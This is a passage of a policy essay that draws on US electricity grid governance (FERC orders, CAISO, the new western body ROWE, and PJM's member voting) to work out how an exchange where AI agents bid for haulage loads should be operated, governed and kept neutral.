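| Planning and expansion | Plans additions to the network | Choosing which routes to add |
| Interregional coordination | Works with neighbouring operators | Links to other exchanges |

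FERC allowed for-profit operators, although all five it had approved by then were non-profits. A company that owned the lines could qualify if it had no financial interest in any trader in the market and no trader controlled it. Britain has since gone further and separated its system operator from the company that owns the lines. Under FERC's test, a business could own the haulage exchange's software and profit from its fees, as long as it had no stake in a haulier.

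Joining a grid operator was voluntary. FERC later proposed to make independent control compulsory but had abandoned the plan by 2005 (Peskoe, 2023, *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicate's Control*). About two-thirds of Americans live in areas with a grid operator (Welton, 2022, *Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era*), but most of the Southeast and much of the West have none. Utilities there still run their own lines under the open-access rules. In 2007, eleven years after Order 888, FERC found that utilities retained "both the incentive and the ability to discriminate against third parties" where those rules left them discretion.

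### What a tilted ranking would cost

On the haulage exchange, A asks 110 a load and the other four hauliers ask 100. If the exchange ranks offers by price, A wins none of the 60 loads, which cost 6,000 in total. If A owns the exchange and lists its own trucks first, it fills all 40 of them for 4,400, and the other hauliers carry the remaining 20 loads for 2,000. The total cost rises by about 7%, to 6,400.

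That figure assumes each haulier receives its own asking price. If the exchange pays every haulier the highest price it accepts, as grid operators do, all 60 loads cost 110 and the bill is 6,600. Under either rule, A's competitors bear most of the damage. When hauliers receive their asking prices, the shippers pay an extra 400, but the other four hauliers lose 4,000 in sales. Someone who checked only the prices would miss the lost sales, and the shippers might not sue over an extra 7%.

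Anyone who sees all the offers can spot this tilt, because a more expensive truck has beaten a cheaper one. It is much harder to spot once the exchange also considers quality, as shippers would want. Suppose A delivers late 3% of the time and the others 5%, and the exchange adds the expected cost of lateness to each offer. If it sets the cost of a late delivery at 400, A's offer counts as 110 + 12 = 122 and the others' as 100 + 20 = 120, so the others still win. If it uses 600, A's offer counts as 128 and the others' as 130. A then fills its 40 trucks, and the shippers again pay 6,400.

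The ranking changes at 500. A late delivery might cost a shipper of fresh fish far more than that and a shipper of gravel far less, so A could plausibly defend 600, and might even be right. To show that A had chosen the number to suit itself, a competitor would need to know what lateness cost the shippers and how A had settled on 600. A would also keep the records of who was late.

### Other ways to favour the owner

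Complaints in the electricity industry suggest several other methods A could use. The haulage examples below are inferred from the electricity cases, and each has an innocent explanation that an outsider would struggle to rule out.

| Lever | Complaint about utilities | What A could do | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Turning down competitors' plants first when a line was overloaded | Give more weight to a quality on which A does well | Shippers care about that quality |
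| Access terms | Enforcing the tariff more strictly against customers than against the utility's own sales staff | Demand large deposits from small hauliers | Small firms default more often |
| Latency (delay in messages) | Giving notice of a cut seven minutes late | Send new loads to A's agent a second early | A's agent runs on a nearby server |
| Identity approval | Taking a long time over studies and confirmations | Take weeks to verify a new haulier's agent | Fraud checks take time |
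| Sight of competitors' traffic | Seeing where competitors' power came from and went | Read B's offers before making its own | Engineers need the data to find faults |

Internal separation should work better against some of these than others. Software can record when each agent received a message and who opened B's offers, so an auditor could check for early notice or snooping more easily than FERC could check what two employees said in private. Separation would fail if A let a single AI agent, or two agents with a shared memory, both run the exchange and price A's trucks. Ranking, access terms and identity approval are harder to police because they call for judgement. FERC was also worried about this kind of discretion in 2007.

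The owners of today's agent marketplaces are already in a position similar to A's, but that isn't evidence that they have favoured their own products.

### The case for letting A run it

One good argument for letting A run the exchange is that A would invest in it in the expectation of finding more work for its trucks, whereas a neutral operator would have only the fees. The grid record does not really test this argument, because utilities had already built the lines when FERC asked them to give up control. It shows how independent operators run an existing network but offers little evidence about who will pay to create one. The new plants in the Northeast do suggest that fair access encourages other companies to invest, but Entergy's 20,000 megawatts suggest that they may also invest where a competitor runs the lines.

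A participant could also make decisions faster than an independent operator. Independent grid operators can be very slow, and Welton blames them for delaying the entry of technologies such as batteries into their markets by years. Peskoe reported that MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, proposed to take until 2030 to carry out a 2020 FERC rule on small, scattered power sources, partly because it had to replace old software. Welton and Peskoe mainly blame such delays on the influence that established companies still have over the operators. If they are right, giving one of those companies full control would speed up the decisions it liked and stop the others.

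If A ran the exchange, it would have a financial reason to fix only the faults that affect A. A crash would leave A's trucks idle along with everyone else's, so A would want to fix it quickly, whereas a non-profit operator has no shareholders who stand to lose money. But if a fault hid E's offers from shippers, A would gain for as long as the fault lasted.

The best argument for letting a participant run the infrastructure is cost. In 1999 FERC expected a new grid operator to cost between under $10 million and several hundred million dollars to set up. It weighed this against forecast savings of $2.4 billion a year nationwide, about 1.1% of the industry's costs. Florida Power & Light objected that no data showed that existing operators had saved customers money. The forecast is also weak evidence that neutrality itself saves money, because it came from a computer model of more efficient use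 of plants and lines and left out any gains from ending market power. A very large utility might have achieved some of the same savings, and Southern Company argued that its own network already covered as large a region as many independent operators did.

For a small exchange, a separate operator could easily cost more than it saved. Suppose the exchange handles 60 loads an hour for 2,500 hours a year, or 150,000 loads. If A tilted the ranking every hour, it would cost the shippers 400 × 2,500 = 1 million a year. If a separate operator cost 2 million a year more than A, the shippers would be better off keeping A as operator. They would break even at 300,000 loads a year, and above that the separate operator would be cheaper. This estimate leaves out the other hauliers' lost sales and assumes that A never raises its price after driving some of them out of business. Still, it suggests that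 internal separation is a reasonable choice for a small exchange but not for a large one.

### What the owners kept

A partial handover can leave the owner with a great deal of power. Seven investor-owned utilities own the vast majority of the transmission lines in PJM's region, according to Peskoe. Across the country, transmission owners can still override some of the grid operator's decisions. Peskoe says they have used this power to protect their own projects from competition and raise costs for newcomers.

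This matters most in planning. Operators' tariffs once gave the local utility the right to build any line the operator planned in the utility's territory. FERC ordered the operators to delete that right in 2011, but Peskoe argues that utilities still keep much of the work away from outside firms. Welton cites an estimate by the consultancy Brattle that more competition to build lines could be worth about $8 billion to customers over five years. Owners can also block improvements to existing lines. Under MISO's rules, a transmission or generation owner can veto the use of one technology that makes transmission more efficient.

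Suppose A handed the daily matching of trucks and loads to a neutral operator but kept the right to decide which routes the exchange served. A might be almost the only haulier on some routes and charge high prices there. It could keep those routes off the exchange, and the shippers who used them would gain nothing from fair ranking on the other routes. The operator therefore has to control how the exchange develops as well as its daily running.

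Peskoe still prefers a flawed independent operator to a utility that runs its own lines, partly because grid operators publish prices and other data that show where the network is congested, while utilities elsewhere disclose little about how they run their networks. On the haulage exchange, published offers and rankings would at least give E evidence for a complaint.

The same conflict has now appeared on the low-voltage lines that serve homes. Software can combine solar panels, batteries and electric cars in many homes so that together they do the work of a power plant. But the local utility often owns the lines they connect to and sells power from its own plants. Eisen, Mormann and Payne write in *Virtual Energy* that the utility can keep these competitors off its network while adding similar equipment of its own. They propose independent operators for local grids, which they claim would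 improve reliability as well as access. This is an argument for a reform rather than a record of results, but it shows that the problem arises wherever a company controls access to a network and also competes on it, even without high-voltage lines or a regional market.

Eisen and colleagues expect utilities to resist a handover, so they suggest a bargain modelled on workers' compensation, the early twentieth-century compromise between American employers and workers over injuries. Even a successful handover can take a long time. PJM spent most of its history in the offices of a single utility and became independent only in the 1990s. Kavulla (2019), in *Problems in Electricity Market Governance*, suggests that PJM's origins still affect how it works, and notes that its board meets in private. The board of MISO, which had no predecessor, meets in public.

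The hauliers could avoid some of this trouble by settling the terms before A builds anything. They might let A run the exchange under internal separation at first, if A agrees to hand over daily operation and the choice of routes once traffic reaches 300,000 loads a year. An agreed formula would set the price of the handover. The other hauliers can bargain for this at the start because A needs their trucks to attract shippers. Once the shippers have settled on A's exchange, a haulier that objects to the terms has nowhere else to find shippers.

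## Who should sit on the operator's board?

If A hands the haulage exchange to a separate organisation, that organisation will need a board. The hauliers and shippers could fill it, a government could appoint it, or everyone could agree on outsiders with no stake in haulage. California's grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), has had a board of users and then one of governor's appointees. Western states are now setting up a board of outsiders to take over the rules of CAISO's regional markets.

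### A board of users

CAISO began running most of California's grid in 1998 with a 26-member board. Most of the seats belonged to classes of users, such as the utilities that owned the lines, city-owned utilities, independent power producers, large industrial customers and households. No class had enough seats to control the board.

This worked badly once a decision moved money from some members to others. Wholesale prices soared in the summer of 2000, partly because of trading abuses, and the board had to set a cap on what CAISO would pay for power. Members representing buyers wanted a low cap, while those representing sellers warned that it would lead power plants to send their electricity to other states. The board cut the cap from $750 per megawatt-hour to $500 at the start of July. An early attempt to lower it to $250 failed, and the board agreed to that figure only in August. In December,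 with supplies short, CAISO's managers went to FERC without the board's approval and asked it to loosen the cap.

The haulage exchange could deadlock in the same way. Suppose shippers need 90 loads moved, so that A's price of 110 applies to all of them, and the board considers a cap of 105. Under the cap, A would withdraw its trucks, leaving 80 for 90 loads, and the shortage would push the price up to 105. The other four hauliers would lose 5 a load, so all five hauliers would vote no. Shippers who expected to get a truck would save 5 a load and vote yes. A board with five seats for each side would tie, and neither side would have much reason to consider the cost of leaving ten loads at the depot.

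In December 2000 FERC ordered CAISO to replace its board with people who had no ties to the market, because it had concluded that a board of users could not act independently or decide quickly enough. The board's divisions had made it slow to respond to the crisis. Still, a better board might not have prevented the crisis, which also had other causes, including a badly designed market and a freeze on the retail prices that two of the largest utilities could charge.

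### A board of the governor's appointees

California replaced the board, though not as FERC had ordered. In January 2001 the state passed a law that gave CAISO a new five-member board, appointed by the governor, with no one representing a power company. However, the state had just begun to buy electricity for utilities that could no longer pay for it, so the governor was choosing the board of a market in which the state was one of the largest buyers.

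FERC decided that this board was not independent either, and in 2002 it ordered CAISO to replace it. CAISO went to court, and in *California Independent System Operator v. FERC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FERC had no power to dismiss the board. FERC had relied on section 206, which covers rates and any "practice" that affects them. It argued that choosing a board was such a practice because the board's decisions affected rates. The court held that a practice had to affect rates directly or be closely related to them. FERC's reading would also have let it choose a utility's chief executive or decide where the utility rented its offices.

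The court left FERC only the option of refusing to recognise CAISO as an independent operator. That is a drastic step to take against an organisation that runs a power grid, and the governor still appoints CAISO's board. A regulator with similar powers over the haulage exchange could reject an unfair ranking rule but might have to leave the directors who wrote it in place. The exchange's founding documents would therefore have to specify who can remove a director and on what grounds.

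Having one state appoint the board became a bigger problem when CAISO's markets spread beyond California. Since 2014, utilities in other western states have been able to trade in its real-time market. The World Resources Institute's *A New Energy Governance Structure Is Coming to Western U.S. Markets* reports that this had saved their customers more than $8.6 billion by July 2026. CAISO opened a day-ahead market to these utilities in May 2026. To reassure them, it shares authority over both markets with a second body of five people, chosen by a committee of western stakeholders. But CAISO's own board can still file a rule change without that body's consent in urgent situations. The West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative's *Pathways Initiative Initial Options Evaluation Framework Paper* calls this power a present-day form of veto.

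Several attempts to change California's law and turn CAISO into a multi-state organisation failed. Plautz (2024), in *Western power market plan would reshape grid oversight*, described the remaining question as whether western states could build a market that California belonged to but did not run. Meanwhile the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator based in Arkansas, began to offer western utilities a competing market. According to *A Vision for the West*, by the industry association Advanced Energy United, many of the utilities that looked at alternatives were reluctant to be tied to California. The association wants the new regional body to succeed, so it has a reason to emphasise this motive. Still, the utilities did not need evidence that California had favoured itself before they looked elsewhere, because one state choosing the board was reason enough.

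### The Regional Organization for Western Energy

In July 2023 a group of state utility commissioners wrote a letter that started work on the Regional Organization for Western Energy (ROWE), according to the Western Interstate Energy Board's *West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative*. ROWE is a non-profit that registered in Delaware in January 2026. California's Assembly Bill 825, which the governor signed in September 2025, allows CAISO to give ROWE authority over the regional markets.

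Several groups helped choose ROWE's first five directors. Companies and organisations with an interest in the market sorted themselves into nine sectors, and each sector put one person on a nominating committee, which also had a seat for state regulators. According to ROWE's *Nominating Committee Representatives*, the members included people from the oil company Shell, the utility PNM, the environmental group NRDC and a California consumer advocate's office. A recruitment firm found candidates, and the committee interviewed them and recommended a list. The volunteers who had designed ROWE then voted on the list, and a temporary board of six made the appointments.

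The temporary board could not approve market rules or sign an agreement with CAISO. These limits mattered because the board's members had ties to interested groups. Its president, Kathleen Staks, had helped lead the design work on behalf of Western Freedom, a group that campaigns for a regional market.

The recruiters looked for six kinds of experience to cover the five seats, according to slides from the West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative (2026):

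- regulation and law
- running a power system
- wholesale energy markets
- leading an electricity organisation across several states
- finance
- the needs of customers

These categories differ from the seats on CAISO's first board. A director with experience of customers' needs brings that knowledge to every decision but has no duty to vote in customers' interests, and no group of customers can replace a director who votes against those interests.

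The timetable called for the appointments by 30 September 2026, and the first board is now in place. On 1 December its chair, Paul Kjellander, a former utility regulator from Idaho, joined CAISO in announcing how the two organizations plan to divide their work. Under the framework described in California ISO's *ROWE and CAISO announce conceptual framework for independent regional market governance*, ROWE alone would decide the rules of the regional markets and approve changes for filing with FERC under section 205. CAISO would run the markets for ROWE, and CAISO's board would keep control of California's transmission lines and the balance between supply and demand there. Under an August draft of ROWE's tariff, the two boards would also share authority over billing, credit, dispute resolution and the unit that watches for manipulation.

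ROWE would therefore write the rules without running the software, and it depends on CAISO for staff and systems. The haulage exchange could divide the work in the same way. A would run the matching program, and an independent board would decide how the program ranked offers. This would be cheaper than building a new system, but the board would need a way to check that A's program followed the board's rules.

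California has agreed to hand over control no earlier than 1 January 2028, and only after three bodies, two of them its own, have checked the new organisation, ROWE. According to the National Law Review's *California's Bold Move Toward a Unified Western Grid* (2025), FERC must approve ROWE's tariff, and CAISO must formally confirm that ROWE meets the criteria in the law. California's utility regulator must reach the same finding before the large private utilities on CAISO's grid can take part. The law lists 13 conditions that ROWE's governance and tariff must meet to protect consumers and the state's authority. ROWE plans to file its tariff in the second quarter of 2027.

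### What makes a director independent

A board of outsiders works only if its directors are independent and stay independent. Grid operators use several kinds of rules to achieve this.

Order 2000 requires that directors have no financial interest in any market participant. The term covers companies that sell or broker power, and FERC can add any other company whose business the operator's decisions would significantly affect.

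ROWE does not have a rule this strict yet. In February 2026 its temporary board considered the general conflict-of-interest policy in ROWE's *Regional Organization for Western Energy Formation Board Meeting* (2026). Under this policy, someone who owns less than 5% of a listed company that deals with ROWE has no conflict. In a $20 billion company, that could be a stake of almost $1 billion. Directors with larger holdings have six months after taking office to sell them. The policy was written for a tax-exempt organisation, and ROWE left FERC's independence requirements for later rules, which it intends to model on CAISO's. The August draft of the West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative's *Regional Organization for Western Energy Governance and Functions Tariff* already rules out any financial interest in market participants or their affiliates. But in late August the new board still had to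 adopt a code of conduct for directors and an updated conflicts policy.

**Cooling-off periods.** A director who recently left a power company may still feel loyal to it, and one who hopes to join a power company soon has a reason to please it now. PJM bars from its board anyone who has been a director, officer or employee of a member company in the previous five years. MISO's period is two years, and it applies after directors leave the board as well as before they join.

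These rules exclude many of the people who know the industry best. An operator can still find experienced directors by recruiting from another region. PJM reported that its members had elected to its board Larry Bekkedahl, a recently retired senior executive of Portland General Electric in Oregon. He had 45 years of experience in the industry, nearly all of it on the other side of the country from PJM's market.

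**Fixed terms.** ROWE's directors will serve three-year terms, with a limit of three full terms. The terms end at different times so that nobody can replace the whole board at once. Removing a director takes a two-thirds vote of the directors in office. On a board of five that means four votes, so a director who votes to stay can be removed only if all the others agree. The board can remove a director without giving a reason, but a governor or utility cannot.

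**Funding.** An operator funded by donations has to keep its donors happy. Grid operators avoid this by charging everyone who uses the market, under a tariff that FERC has accepted. ROWE will eventually do the same, but so far it has needed grants, contributions from interested companies, and credit. In April 2026 CAISO's board voted 5–0 to guarantee a loan of up to $8.5 million for ROWE's start-up costs, according to California ISO's *Decision on Regional Organization for Western Energy loan guarantee for start-up funding* (2026). The guarantee depended on FERC accepting a way to recover the cost through CAISO's tariff. In August, the West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative (2026) told a meeting of CAISO's board that FERC had done so on the 10th.

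An operator funded by a charge on use still faces some financial pressure. Under ROWE's draft tariff, any participant can leave the market after reasonable notice without a penalty, and if a large utility left, the market would lose its fees and its power plants. The right to leave protects states that distrust the new board. It also gives the largest participants more influence than they have under the formal rules. The haulage exchange would face the same problem if A threatened to withdraw its 40 trucks, a third of the total.

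**Nomination and removal.** Formally independent directors can also have little independence in practice if the companies in the market choose them. SPP's members, who are mostly utilities, elect its board. WRI reports that scholars consider that board independent in theory but heavily influenced by the utilities in practice. PJM's members also elect its directors. A committee nominates the candidates, and it consists of one representative from each of five sectors and three board members, one of whom has no vote. In May 2025, PJM's members refused to re-elect two directors, including the chair.

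ROWE's directors will instead elect their own successors from the nominating committee's candidates. The companies can influence who gets on to the list, but they cannot vote out a director who rules against them. Utilities and other organisations that supply power to customers make up four of the committee's nine sectors, so they would need support from a few others to choose the candidates. The opposite danger is that directors will choose successors like themselves. Having to pick from the committee's list reduces this danger but does not remove it.

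### Accountable to whom?

A board that no company, governor or voter can dismiss may serve the public well, but it is unclear what happens if it doesn't. Michael Dworkin and Rachel Aslin Goldwasser published the best-known version of this objection in 2007. Helbing's *Fifteen Years Later* (2023) summarises their argument and traces what became of it.

Dworkin and Goldwasser thought FERC had relied too heavily on competition to keep prices just and reasonable. Grid operators had taken on planning, reliability and other public functions, and FERC, the states, the companies in the market and the public could all claim that the operator should answer to them. These groups want different things and have very unequal power over the operator. Fines do little to hold a non-profit operator accountable, because it recovers its costs from the companies in the market, which pass them on to their customers.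 Dworkin and Goldwasser wanted operators to consider the public interest as well as the interests of the groups FERC counted as stakeholders.

FERC responded in 2008 with Order 719, which required each operator to show that it was responsive to customers and other stakeholders. FERC would judge them on four criteria:

- **Inclusiveness:** whether everyone affected can put their views to the board
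- **Fairness in balancing interests:** whether any one group dominates the others
- **Representation of minority positions:** whether the board hears from those who lost the argument among stakeholders
- **Ongoing responsiveness:** whether the operator keeps listening as circumstances change

Under the order, directors would have to listen to people outside the board but would remain independent and make the decisions themselves. This is a sensible compromise, as long as somebody checks whether the directors listen.

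FERC did not check compliance very closely. All six operators under its authority said they already largely or entirely met the criteria. New York's operator proposed no changes to its governance, although its staff would have to include minority views when briefing the board. MISO promised to record such views in its advisory committee's minutes. At a conference in February 2010, an association of state consumer advocates argued that customers faced barriers to taking part and that the whole structure needed reorganising. Later that year, FERC accepted all six filings on the same day and required no further changes, but said it might return to the subject if concerns persisted.

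Helbing reviewed the research published since then and found that the problems Dworkin and Goldwasser had raised persisted. Critics still describe the operators as closed to the public and too favourable to established companies. Christina Simeone, for example, has proposed that FERC apply two new principles: the sectors should reflect all the groups with a stake, and the market's rules should be neutral. Helbing concludes that Order 719 did not fully deal with the earlier problems, and suggests that FERC should now act on its warning.

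The number of critics is a poor measure of how badly the boards have performed. Much of this research judges operators by how fast they connect wind and solar power, which is only one thing the public needs from a grid. Helbing also credits operators with some successes, such as the new lines that MISO and SPP planned across state borders. Many of the criticisms concern the power of member companies rather than the independence of directors. If members have too much influence, making it easier for them to dismiss directors would give them even more.

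Requiring a board to listen to people achieves little unless someone pays for those people to take part. ROWE's design goes further than Order 719 here. Market participants will fund an organisation for state consumer advocates and a body of state regulators that advises the board. A committee of two or more directors will have to ask states, local power authorities and tribes how a proposed rule would affect their policies, and report the answers before the board votes. An office of public participation will publish neutral explanations of proposals, hold meetings around the region and tell the board how well public participation is working.

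None of these bodies can block a decision. The public participation office also cannot argue for anybody's position. Wyoming's energy authority has asked that the office help small utilities and public-interest groups take part. The state energy offices of Idaho, Utah and Wyoming want the board to consult state regulators on rule changes that affect state policies, and want states to be able to publish what they learn from the market's data. It is too early to know whether any of this will work, because ROWE has not yet governed a market.

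### Choosing directors for an agent exchange

The grid's rules on financial interests would need some changes to protect the haulage exchange. A simple version that barred anyone with a stake in a haulier or a shipper would still admit an employee of the company whose AI model runs most of the hauliers' agents. That company has a lot to gain from the exchange's decisions. If the board required every agent to pass a safety test, for instance, the company would want a test that its model already passed. FERC's broader definition works better here because it covers companies whose business the decisions affect.

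| Candidate | Interest in the exchange's decisions | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Manager at haulier B | Wins or loses loads | Disqualify |
| Employee of a model developer whose agents use the exchange | Sells more if the rules suit its model | Disqualify |
| Employee of the cloud company that hosts the exchange | Negotiates with the board over price and service | Disqualify |
| Professor whose research a model developer funds | Needs the next grant | Disqualify until the funding ends |
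| Executive who left a shipper last year | May own shares or hope to return | Wait for the cooling-off period to end |
| Retired judge with savings in a broad index fund | Owns a tiny share of almost everything | Allow |

These suggestions are inferences from the grid's rules, and the categories overlap more than the table shows. Google develops models, rents out computing power, sells agents and backs a payment protocol. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. An employee of Amazon's cloud business therefore has an indirect interest in how the exchange treats agents that run on Claude. A useful rule would count these investments as ties even when the investor doesn't control the company.

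It would also set its limits in money rather than percentages. A director with $1 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion owns 0.0001% of it. That is far below any percentage limit a grid operator would use, but the director might still think about the share price before voting. An index fund raises less concern because a rule that helps one of its companies will often hurt another.

A more lenient approach would let people from these companies join the board but leave the room when their employer's interests come up. This works on boards where conflicts are rare, but a director from Google would have to leave for discussions about models, hosting, payments and competing agents, which would make up most of the agenda. Recusal makes more sense for a director with a single narrow tie, such as a brother who drives for haulier D.

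Cooling-off periods are harder to transfer to AI. PJM's five-year rule would require someone joining the exchange's board in December 2026 to have left the AI industry by December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. MISO's two-year rule would let them stay in the industry until December 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic released MCP. The exchange also can't recruit directors from another region, as PJM did, because the big model developers and cloud companies sell everywhere.

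The board may not need such people, though. ROWE's draft tariff provides for an independent expert who will explain technical questions to the directors and assess whether proposed rules are fair. The haulage exchange could hire a specialist in AI agents on the same terms and fill the board with people who have run or regulated payment systems, stock exchanges or grid operators. Directors with no background in AI might defer too much to the expert, so the expert would need to meet the same independence tests as the directors. A two-year cooling-off period seems a reasonable compromise for the expert, who advises but does not vote.

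### People who run no agents

The exchange's decisions would also affect many people who never use it. If the matching program rewards the fastest delivery, drivers may get shorter breaks, and people who live near a busy depot may hear trucks all night. A haulier with two trucks and no agent might lose all its customers to the exchange. On a board of users, shippers would argue for low prices and large hauliers for full trucks, but nobody would have a reason to raise these problems.

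The exchange could reserve a board seat for drivers, but this would bring back the problem of CAISO's first board. Small hauliers would then want a seat too, and each new member would arrive with instructions from a group. ROWE's approach of keeping directors independent and paying for advocates who can question them seems better suited to the exchange. In the earlier example, a separate operator would pay for itself at 300,000 loads a year. At that traffic, a charge of 0.50 a load, about half of one per cent of the load's price, would raise 150,000 a year. That might pay for one or two people to read proposals, commission studies and speak at meetings.

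Choosing the advocates would be harder than paying for them. ROWE can turn to consumer advocates whose offices already exist under state law. Drivers have unions in some places, but the residents near a depot may have no organisation. Those who run the exchange should not choose their own critics, so a local government or a transport regulator could appoint someone for the residents. The exchange's founding documents should also require the board to answer the advocates' objections in writing before it votes, since advisers have very little influence if directors can ignore them without explanation. ROWE's bylaws already require a public process for the board to receive and respond to state regulators' recommendations.

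## Should the participants vote on the rules?

An independent board can listen to the hauliers and shippers and then overrule them. The companies may want more protection, such as the power to approve or reject, by vote, any change to how the exchange ranks offers. PJM, which serves 67 million people between Illinois and the Atlantic coast, gives its members this power over many of its most important rules. In July 2026 the chairman of FERC said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" over its governance, and threatened to impose reforms.

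### What the members control

A board of nine voting directors oversees PJM, and a Members Committee elects the directors and votes on proposed rules. Whether the committee's vote binds the board depends on which document contains the rule.

The tariff and a companion agreement cover transmission service, the connection of new power plants, and the capacity market, which pays plants to be available in future years. The board consults the members about changes to these rules but can file them under section 205 even if the members object. A separate Operating Agreement covers the energy market, emergency procedures and the planning of new regional lines. Changing it requires a two-thirds vote of the members. Without that vote, the board can seek a change only under section 206, which is harder to use and has no 60-day deadline.

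The Operating Agreement also governs the election of directors and the members' own votes, so the members can block most attempts to remove their veto. In comments to FERC in July, PJM (2026) called much of this division "an accident of history" that dates from its formation.

The division affects how long reforms take. In August 2023 the members could not agree on changes to the capacity market, so the board filed two sets of its own only about two months later, in October. That same month PJM began to reform its reserves, the plants it pays to stand ready in case others fail. It needs the members' approval for many of those rules. The members approved some early changes in 2024, but by July 2026 the working group had met 42 times, and PJM was aiming for a final vote that October. PJM believes it might have moved faster if it had been able to file alone. The two reforms differ too much to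 compare cleanly.

### How two sectors can stop a proposal

Each voting member belongs to one of five sectors. The committee scores each sector from 0 to 1, according to the share of its votes in favour, and adds up the five scores. A proposal needs 3.335 out of 5, or just over two-thirds, to pass. Any two sectors can block a proposal if all their votes are against it, because the total then cannot exceed 3.

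A large majority of members can therefore lose a vote. Suppose three sectors have 100 members each and two have 20 each. Everyone in the large sectors votes for a proposal, but only 10% of each small sector does. The score is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.2, and the proposal fails even though 304 of the 340 members (89%) voted for it.

The same proposal, with its score of 3.2, or 64% of the total, would have passed under the thresholds that some other operators use. Seth Blumsack directs a research network on grid operators' governance at Penn State University. His submission to FERC, *Comments Based on Research from the RTO Governance Research Network* (2026), reports that New York's operator requires 58% for most votes and New England's requires 60% for market rules.

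PJM's real sectors are even more unequal than those in the example.

| Sector | Main members | Voting members | Number that voted on large loads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission Owners | Utilities with high-voltage lines | 12 | 9–10 |
| End-Use Customers | Industrial users and state consumer advocates | 37 | 19–20 |
| Electric Distributors | City-owned and cooperative utilities | 45 | 33 |
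| Generation Owners | Companies with power plants | 110 | 32 |
| Other Suppliers | Financial traders and everyone else | 321 | 17–18 |

If all 525 members voted, the 12 transmission owners and 25 of the end-use customers could defeat a proposal that the other 488 supported. A proposal could also pass with only 39% of members in favour if all the Other Suppliers opposed it and everyone else supported it.

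Weighting the votes by sector makes sense because the Other Suppliers would have 61% of the total if each member's vote counted equally. They could block any proposal and would need only a few more votes to pass one, even though many of them trade electricity without owning power plants or power lines.

PJM's members approved 66 of the 75 issues (88%) that reached its senior committees between 2023 and mid-2026. Many of these issues were narrow or uncontroversial, but the failures included some of the most important questions PJM faced.

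In November 2025 the members voted on twelve plans for data centres and other very large users of electricity. None passed. The most popular scored 2.333, and PJM's own plan scored 1.933. Only about 22% of eligible members voted. Among the 321 Other Suppliers, 17 or 18 voted, and they decided a fifth of the result. In February 2026 the board acted without the members and asked FERC to approve a faster way to connect new power plants. The board could do this under section 205 because the connection rules are in the tariff.

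### What researchers have found

For *PJM Governance* (2017), Christina Simeone, then a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed people from all five sectors and examined PJM's data and legal documents. She found that the process worked very well except on issues that involved a lot of money or the balance of power between groups. On those issues, companies that bought electricity often blocked proposals in the senior committees.

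She found no clear bias in favour of established companies, but they did have some advantages. In PJM's lower committees, which prepare proposals for the Members Committee, each subsidiary of a large company can have its own vote. The company can use these votes to stop a proposal before the other members can consider it. The sectors also overlap. In 2015, six members of the Transmission Owners sector had interests in power plants that could supply more than half of the capacity PJM needed for its summer peak.

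Blumsack, Kyungjin Yoo, Nicholas Johnson and Zachary Teti later analysed how individual members voted in the Members Committee. They found two coalitions on the most contentious issues. Generation and transmission owners tended to vote together, as did electric distributors and end-use customers. The first coalition blocked changes to the capacity market that might have lowered its cost, and the second blocked changes that might have raised it. Both coalitions therefore used the veto, whereas Simeone's findings might suggest that only buyers did.

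PJM's two levels of committee can work against each other, as they did in 2019. A supply-side company proposed a compromise on how PJM should price reserves, which won broad support in a lower committee. Voting records show that distributors and end-use customers then defeated it in the Members Committee. The board took its own proposal to FERC under section 206 that March.

Other studies are more critical of the established companies. Blumsack cites a 2017 paper for the think tank R Street by Mark James, Kevin Jones and colleagues, and a 2022 article by the law professor Daniel Walters and the economist Andrew Kleit. Both describe a process that adapts slowly and makes it harder for new companies and technologies to enter the market. Walters and Kleit also found that the process benefits the companies that helped design it.

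Blumsack does not think the votes in PJM's Members Committee show that one group consistently wins. But if each coalition can block the other, the existing rules survive, and companies that have built their businesses around those rules gain from the deadlock even when they lose individual votes. Johnson, Lenhart and Blumsack traced such tensions back well over a decade. The governance system dates from a time when PJM was mainly a technical organisation, but PJM has since taken on the capacity market and a larger role in planning.

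Taking part is also expensive. PJM held more than 400 meetings with its members and others in 2025, and following them takes staff and technical knowledge that small companies may not have. Teti and Blumsack found that about 60% of eligible members never voted in the Members Committee over thirteen years. Some were probably not interested, since a small trader may not care how PJM plans its power lines. Many companies also vote through a proxy, so a few people can decide whether a proposal goes ahead.

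### Operators whose members only advise

MISO's members also vote on proposals, but their votes are only advice to the board. CAISO has no general committee of members and collects comments instead of holding votes. In both cases, companies can still challenge a change at FERC after the operator files it.

Advisory voting does not guarantee speed, though. MISO's members have no veto, yet MISO proposed taking until 2030 to implement the 2020 rule on small power sources.

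Binding votes do not always lead to stalemate. Blumsack reports that research has not found the same stalemate in New York and New England, whose voting systems most closely resemble PJM's. Their lower thresholds for passing a proposal may be part of the reason. Lowering PJM's threshold to 3.0 would have let the 2019 compromise pass.

The voting method also matters. When PJM's members voted separately on twelve plans for large users, each company could support its favourite and reject the rest, so the board learned little about which compromise most of them could accept. Blumsack suggests asking members to rank the options, which would at least identify the one with the widest support. He also describes SPP's voting system, which has only two sectors, transmission owners and the companies that use their lines. Its formula prevents one sector from defeating a proposal that the other supports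 strongly enough.

### The dispute of 2026

PJM expects demand to grow by 32 gigawatts by 2030, 30 of them from data centres. As prices rose, the White House and governors of both parties blamed PJM for failing to get enough new power plants built. Pennsylvania's governor threatened to pull the state out of PJM.

FERC held a conference on PJM's governance on 23 July. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reported broad support there for a more independent board, possibly with advisory voting. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, gave PJM and its members until the end of September to agree on credible reforms. Another commissioner, David LaCerte, promised to use every legal power FERC had, "and maybe some more", according to *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026).

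LaCerte also wanted the members to state their positions publicly, and on 30 July FERC sent out twenty questions about possible reforms. PJM ran its own survey, and 52 companies replied. They agreed on only a few points, such as longer terms for directors.

On 10 August FERC announced that confidential mediation would begin on 1 September and told PJM to prepare proposals. PJM (2026) filed eight on 21 August.

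| Subject | Existing arrangement | PJM's proposal |
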